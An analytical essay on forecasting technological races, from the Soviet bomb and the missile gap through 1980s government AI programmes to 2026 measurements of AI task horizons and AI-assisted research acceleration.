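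Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of intelligence material ran to about 3,000 pages, and in October 1945 Fuchs supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. The Soviets read public documents just as closely. The first release of Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. The Americans had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

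The United States had some warning that the Soviets were interested in nuclear technology. During the war the Soviets, then allies, officially asked for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans sent the uranium but made sure it was impure.

The Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and fifty people and a spy network were a cheap way to keep up with a technology that might not work. The Americans spent the money to find out whether it would, and when Hiroshima showed that it did, Stalin committed in full. The first Soviet test still took another four years, while the Americans had needed 34 months from their own full commitment. Spies could supply a design, but the Soviets had to mine the uranium and build the plants themselves, in a country the war had wrecked.

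By the usual estimate, spying saved the Soviets one or two years, which explains only part of the American error. Without spies, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before the CIA's most probable date. The rest of the error came from the assumptions about uranium and from underrating Soviet scientists. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later established, mostly from Soviet scientific periodicals, that the Soviets had begun atomic work at about the same time as the Americans.

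Ord sets out the dates at which the first five nuclear powers acquired three weapons.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

The second country to build an atomic bomb was four years behind the first. The gap was one year for the hydrogen bomb and for missiles. The hydrogen bomb figure counts the Soviet device of 1953, which got most of its power from fission. The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The later dates also depend on when each country decided to try, so they don't measure how long catching up takes.

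### The surprise of 1949 and the hydrogen bomb

On 9 September 1949, Hillenkoetter handed Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause (Burr 2019). The United States could easily have missed it, because an interim detection network was in routine operation only by that spring. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes how Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted a detection system to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor" at a time when analysts expected no test soon. The system was a good hedge because it did not depend on the forecast being right.

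Some American policies had been easier to defend while the atomic monopoly looked secure. Truman kept military budgets low and relied on atomic bombers to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. In the talks on international control that began in 1946, the Americans proposed to give up their bombs only after an inspection system was working, and the Soviets refused. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years had little reason to ask what they would do without it, though neither policy followed directly from a forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953.

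The surprise most clearly affected work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to fuse light atoms and can be made hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. They doubted that the known design would work, and argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had. Strauss, Teller and Lawrence argued for the programme. On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. Officials who were there said the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice.

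Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but not when. This was understandable after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, since nobody could have given him a date he had reason to trust. But his question left out the advisers' main point, that arriving second might do the United States little harm as long as it could still retaliate. Oppenheimer's group was also right about the design, which did not work. In 1951, a year after the decision, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did. However, Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet one.

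### Hundreds of missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

The Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, was already studying American defences for President Eisenhower. Its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, told him on 4 November that the country's active defences were almost insignificant, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). The panel's final report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report, warned that Soviet missiles might leave the American bomber force almost completely vulnerable by 1959. It proposed raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600.

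That December the intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Over the next two years they moved the dates back, and in February 1960 they issued their first forecast of missiles on launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares that forecast with the numbers later analysis established.

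| Launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Forecast of February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force dissent | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. That date mattered most, because the analysts thought the Soviets would then have their best chance to threaten American bombers on the ground, before the United States had missiles in protected silos.

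### Capacity, boasts and budgets

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's board of estimates, described the difficulty in a draft briefing note of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Americans monitored the Soviet test range and knew a good deal about the rocket, but their evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that Kent would have preferred to give no numbers. He felt he had to give them because the weapon was so important.

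The analysts filled the gap with estimates of Soviet production capacity. The low end of the February 1960 forecast corresponded to the output of one missile factory and the high end to the output of two. The analysts had to assume that Soviet leaders would use that capacity as soon as they could. But those leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build very few of the first model and wait for a smaller successor. The first model weighed some 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in the rocket for long.

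Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA papers that year presented the claim as fact. Such a boast is poor evidence, because a leader has more reason to make it when he has few missiles.

Soviet missile testing, however, was slower than expected. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had conducted only 15 by the time it met in August. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding deliberately and was not the crash effort analysts had assumed, and the agencies adopted this view. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, explained that the estimates now dealt with what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected that the administration was changing the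 basis of the estimates to make the gap disappear. The change improved the estimates, but they were still far too high.

The failure to find any missile sites deserved more weight than it got. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts had estimated from American experience that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, and they saw no sign of a workforce near that size. They attributed the lack of confirmed sites to the large areas that the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, had not photographed.

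A rough calculation, using invented figures for coverage, shows how much this explanation can account for. A launch complex took at least 18 months to build, so a force of 140 launchers in mid-1961 needed about 18 complexes of eight launchers each under construction by early 1960. Suppose the complexes were evenly spread and photographs covered a fifth of the likely areas. The chance of missing all 18 is then 0.8 to the power of 18, or about 2%. If the photographs covered only a tenth, the chance is 15%. The true chance was somewhat higher, because photo interpreters who had never seen a deployed Soviet ICBM might not have recognised one. Even so, the forecasters should have lowered their estimate a long way when no sites were found.

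Parkinson and Potter also point to the interests of the armed services. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, always gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In 1960 the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 200 by mid-1961, the CIA predicted 150, and the Army and Navy predicted 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. However, a service's interest in an estimate does not prove the estimate wrong. The Army and Navy had as much at stake as the Air Force, and their estimate was the closest. The CIA had no missile program to fund and was still wrong by a factor of more than 30, so budgets cannot be the main explanation.

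### The correction of 1961

The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights. In August the United States recovered its first usable film from a spy satellite, and in December a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time. Satellite pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Early in 1961 American monitors detected flights of the smaller missile. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed, but warned that the force would eventually be large.

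The June 1961 estimate still gave 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, though the Army and Navy dissented and said there were only "a few". On 6 September, Cabell (1961) told the White House on behalf of the CIA, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, that the estimate was probably too high. He thought the Soviets had deliberately built few missiles, although they could have built many more, and had used their space successes to suggest they had built more.

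The formal revision, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), came on 21 September and put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Many accounts, including Daniel Ellsberg's, say it found exactly four missiles at a single site, but the figure of four comes from later analysis. The revision forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the Soviets had 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

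The same document estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. The analysts had been right all along about these missiles and about the Soviet Union's ability to build large numbers of missiles, but they had misjudged which kinds it would choose to build.

### What the two errors cost

In both cases, physical evidence pointed to the right answer. The calcium shipments implied a large plutonium programme in 1947, and the missing construction workers implied a small missile programme in 1960. American analysts gave more weight to a general belief about the Soviets, which was that they lacked uranium in the first case and that they wanted superiority in the second. The missile error was easier to correct because launch sites are visible for many months before they are ready. A plutonium plant is visible too, but photographs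 of it do not show how close its owners are to a bomb, and only the fallout from a test settled that question.

American officials were late to realize that a Soviet bomb was near, but this did little direct military harm, because the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs in 1949 and the Soviets needed years to build up a stock. The delay mainly left Truman's advisers less time to think. If Truman had expected a Soviet test in 1949, they could have spent two or three years debating the hydrogen bomb and whether to seek an agreement against it. Instead they had about four months, while still reacting to the shock of the test.

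The false alarm over missiles cost more money. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in his first months as president he sped up the programs for Minuteman, a new land-based missile, and the Polaris submarines. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and ICBMs, wanted some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times as many as the country eventually built, according to Gresham. By the time the gap disappeared from American estimates in September 1961, the United States had roughly 40 ICBMs and was already ahead, but the build-up continued.

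In his argument about mistaken races, Belfield thinks the scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That estimate is too high for the missiles themselves, because the Atlas, the first American ICBM, had been a top national priority since 1955 and entered service in 1959. It is more plausible for the size of the missile force. Some of the spending on a larger force would have made sense even without the scare, since missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on runways.

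The corrected estimate led a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, to announce in October 1961 that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet ones, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviets then built the large force that Penkovsky had predicted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake American deployments.

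## The Japanese and American AI programmes of the 1980s: starting before the science was ready

Twenty years after the missile gap, officials in Washington again feared losing a technological lead, this time to Japan, an ally that published its plans. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The United States and Britain responded in 1983 with large programmes of their own. Neither Japan nor the United States built the reasoning machines it had planned, largely because nobody yet knew how.

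### How Washington and London read the Japanese plan

The central idea of the Japanese project was that future computers would work mainly by logical inference, drawing conclusions from a store of facts and rules, and would use many processors in parallel to do it quickly. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, explains this idea in *Aim of the Project*. The engineers were to build a prototype by the end of the project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

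DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, saw Japan's programme as a bid for world leadership. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on basic AI technology. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and Kahn feared that AI would be next. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that many in Congress found the Japanese threat more alarming than the Soviet one.

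Kahn also had reasons unrelated to Japan. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good American researchers short of money. His May 1983 draft replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main threat but kept the same three research fields. Kahn therefore probably cited a foreign rival more to win support than because the rivalry motivated him.

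In Britain, the computer industry asked for a response, citing "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). The government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, and the programme named after him had £350 million for five years. The government paid £200 million of this and industry £150 million (Elektor, *Computers of tomorrow*, 1986). *To every thing there is a season* (University of Manchester, 2018), written by one of the programme's evaluators, describes it as still the largest of its kind in the country.

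The encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme* lists four fields of research: chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers. Firms and universities worked on them together. The programme did not depend on getting a single machine to work, so one missing breakthrough could not make it fail, but this also made its success hard to judge. Its funding shrank from 1988.

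### What DARPA promised

Kahn wanted to pay for promising research and follow it wherever it led. He compared the work to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have said in advance what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to get the money from Congress and insisted on military uses with set dates. Cooper largely won, and DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a programme costing about $600 million over its first five years, with annual spending rising from $50 million in the first year to $150 million in the third. The programme had three applications, one for each armed service, and DARPA expected the applications' requirements to "pull" the research forward.

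All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply a large set of rules taken from human experts.

| Application | What it was to do | What DARPA thought it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Drive itself up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, and report what it found | 6,500 rules applied at 7,000 a second, and 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision | Drove slowly on paved roads; cancelled |
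| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Talk with a combat pilot, take over routine tasks and warn of faults | Several thousand rules for the basic flight systems alone, processed perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible | Some useful components; cancelled |
| Battle management (Navy) | Infer enemy intentions, then propose, simulate and explain plans | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second | Two useful expert systems |

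An expert system of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle's vision system needed a computer at least 250 times, and perhaps 3,000 times, faster than the most powerful conventional machines, which ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

Clinton Kelly, who managed the vehicle programme, asked experienced vision researchers what dates were reasonable. He thought their answers were far too cautious and "added twenty percent" to them. The researchers, who would have to do the work, objected strenuously that the schedule was too tight. Kelly settled for a slower schedule, which they still thought was too hard, although he considered it too easy.

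### Three applications, one success

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The research groups meant to supply its vision software got their contracts later, some a year later. Meanwhile DARPA added an early demonstration, scheduled for May 1985, so Martin's engineers bought most of the components off the shelf. At the demonstration, the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road in just under 18 minutes, about walking pace. It passed a harder test that November, with a sharp curve and speeds of up to 10 km/h on the straight.

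Detecting the road then proved much harder than expected. Shadows, low sun, tracked-in dirt and patches of fresh asphalt all confused the vehicle. One road-following program ran quickly but worked only on flat ground. Another could handle hills but failed on curves. A third handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

The demonstrations also hindered the research. Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left outside researchers little chance to try risky ideas on the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon University therefore built its own, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, which moved at ten centimetres a second in early tests. DARPA eventually cancelled Martin's vehicle, but researchers were still using Navlab almost twenty years after the programme began.

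The pilot's associate needed five expert systems to work together. DARPA had hoped to supply its applications with one general-purpose program that combined all the field's main techniques, but the contractors never combined them in a form the applications could use.

Battle management went better, partly because the navy decided what it needed. At Pearl Harbor the developers set up a test room near the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and had experienced officers try each version of the software. The task was also easier in one important way, since the software did not have to interpret camera images.

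DARPA was right that some parts of AI were ready, but wrong about which. Expert systems and vision had looked the most promising, but Roland and Shiman count them as the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition and understanding ordinary written language met or exceeded their 1983 goals. Those goals were ambitious. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* cites a 10,000-word vocabulary in an office and 500 words in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

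### Why money could not buy the missing parts

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use "surface area" to mean how easily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet worked out what the parts were. They think DARPA made this mistake with Strategic Computing by judging that it was already on the "runway", the stage at which a sprint can succeed.

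However, the programme was very small for a sprint. It cost about $100 million a year, less than 0.003% of American GDP, while the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4%. Its budget was also cut in 1986 and 1987. Its failure alone doesn't prove that a full-sized sprint would have failed.

The problems that stalled DARPA's programme are better evidence that it started before the science was ready. DARPA got much faster computers, including machines with thousands of processors working in parallel, but AI researchers could not turn that power into general machine intelligence. They had no reliable method for computer vision, and hiring more engineers to improve the existing methods would not necessarily have produced one.

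DARPA's plan divided the problem into a pyramid, with chips and computer designs near the bottom, AI functions such as vision above them, and the three applications near the top. But nobody knew what a solution would look like for several of these parts, and an application could fail if any one of them was missing. For example, if a vehicle needed four independent breakthroughs and each had a 60% chance (an invented figure) of coming on time, the chance of getting all four would be 0.6⁴, or 13%. Spending enough to raise one of those chances to 90% would raise the overall chance only to 19%.

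The Manhattan Project also had steps that had to succeed, but it had several routes to the explosive material. If four independent routes each have a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97%. Extra money helps much more in that situation, because it can pay for another route.

The schedule made matters worse by requiring the engineers to start designing the vehicle before the research meant to support it had produced anything. To meet the demonstration dates, they had to build with what they could already buy rather than wait for breakthroughs that might never come.

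The British based their 1941 estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb on a theory and a measurement. DARPA, by contrast, got its figures of 6,500 rules and billions of instructions a second by scaling up from laboratory experiments. No theory implied that a vehicle with 6,500 rules would recognise a road in shadow. By 2002 the fastest computers, though much too big for a vehicle, had reached a trillion operations a second, ten times DARPA's highest estimate for vision. Even so, Roland and Shiman wrote that none of the Navlabs did what DARPA had promised in 1983.

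When the British cost estimate proved far too low, the Americans could pay the difference, but DARPA could not make up for a missing method with more money.

### Was Japan a real threat?

Japan spent about $40 million a year on the Fifth Generation, less than half of what DARPA spent on its response, Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. They give Strategic Computing some of the credit, but note that even some of its supporters think Japan had chosen the wrong technical path before the United States reacted.

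The comparison with memory chips was misleading. Japanese firms could win in that market by making a well-understood product better and more cheaply. Skill in manufacturing gave Japan much less of an advantage in building a reasoning machine, because nobody knew what one would consist of.

When the project ended in 1992, its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had once called it too reckless and now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals", according to a New York Times report reproduced by San José State University. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of all countries. The project's early statements of purpose give this argument some support, though it is a convenient one to make after a commercial failure.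 They had promised original research with results open to the rest of the world, partly to answer the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) praised the project's research for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its enormous gains from parallel computing. Anyone could use these results, so they gave Japan little lasting lead.

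American officials had less excuse for this misjudgement than for their fear of a German bomb. Japan's progress was uncertain, but it did not keep its programme secret. It announced its aims, held international conferences and intended to publish.

### What the false alarm cost

DARPA spent $1,000,417,776 on Strategic Computing over eleven budget years. This was in addition to its existing computing budget, so the programme did not take money from DARPA's other computing research. If Kahn was right that researchers were underfunded, it also took few of them from more urgent work. In these respects, acting on the alarm of the 1980s disrupted other work less than acting on one about the bomb would have in 1939.

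By the late 1980s DARPA officials could see that Strategic Computing would not reach its goals. They shifted the money to high-performance computing and let the programme end quietly on 30 June 1993. Congress never demanded a full account of what had gone wrong, which made it harder for the government to learn from the mistake. AI research had meanwhile fallen into another "AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence. Broken promises probably contributed, though it is hard to say how much this one programme was to blame.

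Roland and Shiman also describe useful by-products. The best known is DART, software for planning military transport. Some people claim that its use in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, but that is hard to check and leaves out the large sums spent on computers and chips. DARPA's support also helped establish parallel computing, although the machines were hard to program and Thinking Machines, one of the two main suppliers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. MOSIS, a service that had chips made from designs by university researchers and students, trained a generation of designers. But Kahn had started it before Strategic Computing existed, so it might well have continued without the scare over Japan.

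Treleaven wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Before the project, European firms and universities had very little contact, even within the same country. He thought the most valuable part of the project was the plan itself, because it brought Japan's experts together, gathered ideas from around the world and passed the results to industry.

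Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed to produce machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. Both judgements seem fair. Kahn's original approach of funding research without fixed dates might have produced most of the same by-products with fewer broken promises, though Cooper may have been right that Congress would not have paid for it.

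The cost was low only because the programme was small. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, Strategic Computing would have cost about $14 billion in 1983 alone, fourteen times what DARPA spent on it in total. There were too few AI researchers to use that much money well, so most of it would probably have gone on hardware, or on recruiting scientists and engineers from other fields to work on problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

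## How near transformative AI is: the evidence governments have in 2026

In 1983 DARPA had no agreed way to tell whether AI was ready for a large, fast programme, and it guessed wrong. In 2020 Levin and Maas asked how to tell more reliably when artificial general intelligence (AGI) had come within reach of a project like the Manhattan Project. By AGI they meant AI at or above human level in every kind of thinking.

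Their answer depends on surface area, meaning how easily many people can share the work. Surface area grows as theory improves. Before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, money could have bought almost no progress towards AGI, because nobody had properly stated the problem. At the other extreme, scientists would have answered every question and a government would only need to pay for the computers. The runway begins between these extremes, when a sprint could achieve in three and a half to eight years what would otherwise take more than ten. The lower figure comes from the Manhattan Project and the upper from the moon landing.

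Levin and Maas considered three possibilities. AI might be approaching a runway but still need basic research. It might already be on one, if reaching AGI only required making existing systems much larger. Or there might be no runway, because one cheap discovery would suddenly turn existing machines and software into AGI. They thought the first possibility was the most likely.

### The signs of 2020, checked again

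The evidence was mostly the behavior of people with inside knowledge. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have an engineering plan for AGI. None had an annual budget of even a few billion dollars, although several technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing plan. No government seemed to be rushing to build AGI.

The money has changed the most. Levin and Maas put 0.4% of American GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, at about $80 billion a year. GDP is now above $30 trillion, so the same share is roughly $125 billion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the RAND Corporation, report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. That figure comes from the companies' plans for 2025, and spending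 has risen since. Levin and Maas had assumed that a project on the Manhattan scale would be beyond the means of private firms, but four firms were already spending more than twice as much. (The comparison is rough, since data centres also serve ordinary customers and the Manhattan Project had only one purpose.)

AI laboratories now give dates. OpenAI aims to have a system that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. He expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build its successors. His forecast includes a date and a mechanism, but not an agreed list of the problems that remain. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award,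 argues that language models cannot reach human level because they have no model of the world and cannot plan.

No government has yet begun a sprint to build transformative AI, and of all the signs, this one has changed least. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and leaves companies to build the systems. But the lack of a state sprint is weaker evidence of how near transformative AI is than it was in 2020, because a government has little reason to pay for a sprint that companies are already paying for.

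A calculation with invented figures shows how strongly the spending suggests that AI is on a runway. Suppose spending on this scale is 95% likely if AI is on a runway, and 50% likely if it is not, because chatbots and coding tools can earn some of the money back. A government that starts with a 20% chance of a runway should raise it to about 32% when it sees the spending. Had it seen no such spending, it should have cut the chance to about 2%. So the heavy spending since 2020 is only modest evidence for a runway, although its absence in 2020 was good evidence against one. Sarma and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The firms that invest most also make the boldest claims, and each may be spending mainly because it fears that a competitor will get there first.

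Levin and Maas also proposed technical signs, for which the evidence is mixed. One sign is a known relationship between resources and results. Researchers have found that a model's error rate falls predictably as they add computing power and data, but nobody knows what error rate would amount to general intelligence. Another sign is fast feedback. A computer can check a program or a mathematical answer in seconds, but finding out whether a new line of research was worth starting may take years. The surface area therefore looks large for part of the problem and is unknown for the rest.

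### Task horizons and their ceiling

The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. There is also an 80% horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.

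An AI model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, and recently it has doubled about every four months. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reached nearly five hours in December 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026, reached at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about four hours.

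The length of task Mythos Preview can handle depends heavily on the reliability a user needs. On METR's type of curve, those two numbers imply that the odds of success are roughly 16 hours divided by the time the task takes a person. A four-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. For 99% reliability, the task would have to take a person less than ten minutes, and few people would let a system run a laboratory unsupervised if they could trust it only on tasks that short.

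METR also warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set of tasks, because when a model passes nearly all of them, too few hard tasks remain to locate its limit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a burst of doublings in the easy range could look like acceleration. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to linear, so this criticism applies less to the most recent gains.

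On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks sample little of what judgement involves, but choosing what to test next is a large part of research.

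Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to get around the limits of any single test. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a doubling every four months is about 15 points a year. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion from index points to task length comes from METR's own data, so his estimate does not independently confirm METR's trend.

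Neither METR nor Epoch AI sells AI models, but both need the cooperation of companies that do, which is risky. For example, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only when OpenAI announced its new model's score.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

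Benchmark scores matter more for timing if AI is helping to build its successors, because progress could then speed up. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed outside study of AI's role in AI development at a leading laboratory. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data on training and unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic staff.

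Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. By these estimates, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times their earlier pace without AI's help.

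Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the gap between 12 and 2 may have a simple explanation. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast, because the unchanged 45% would take up most of the time.

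METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. It also said it might have overstated the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The result also relies on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with a released model, was 1.7 times. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

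Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. But its chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time, and a report of rapid acceleration is awkward for a company under pressure about safety. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that a full account could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is about as close as a laboratory has come to claiming the kind of roadmap that Levin and Maas looked for in 2020, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

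METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published that day, that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the size of the acceleration surprised METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

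### Shorter tasks inside the companies

Company data on real work suggest that AI can reliably handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks indicate. In September OpenAI published figures on how often its AI succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths, and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from these that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

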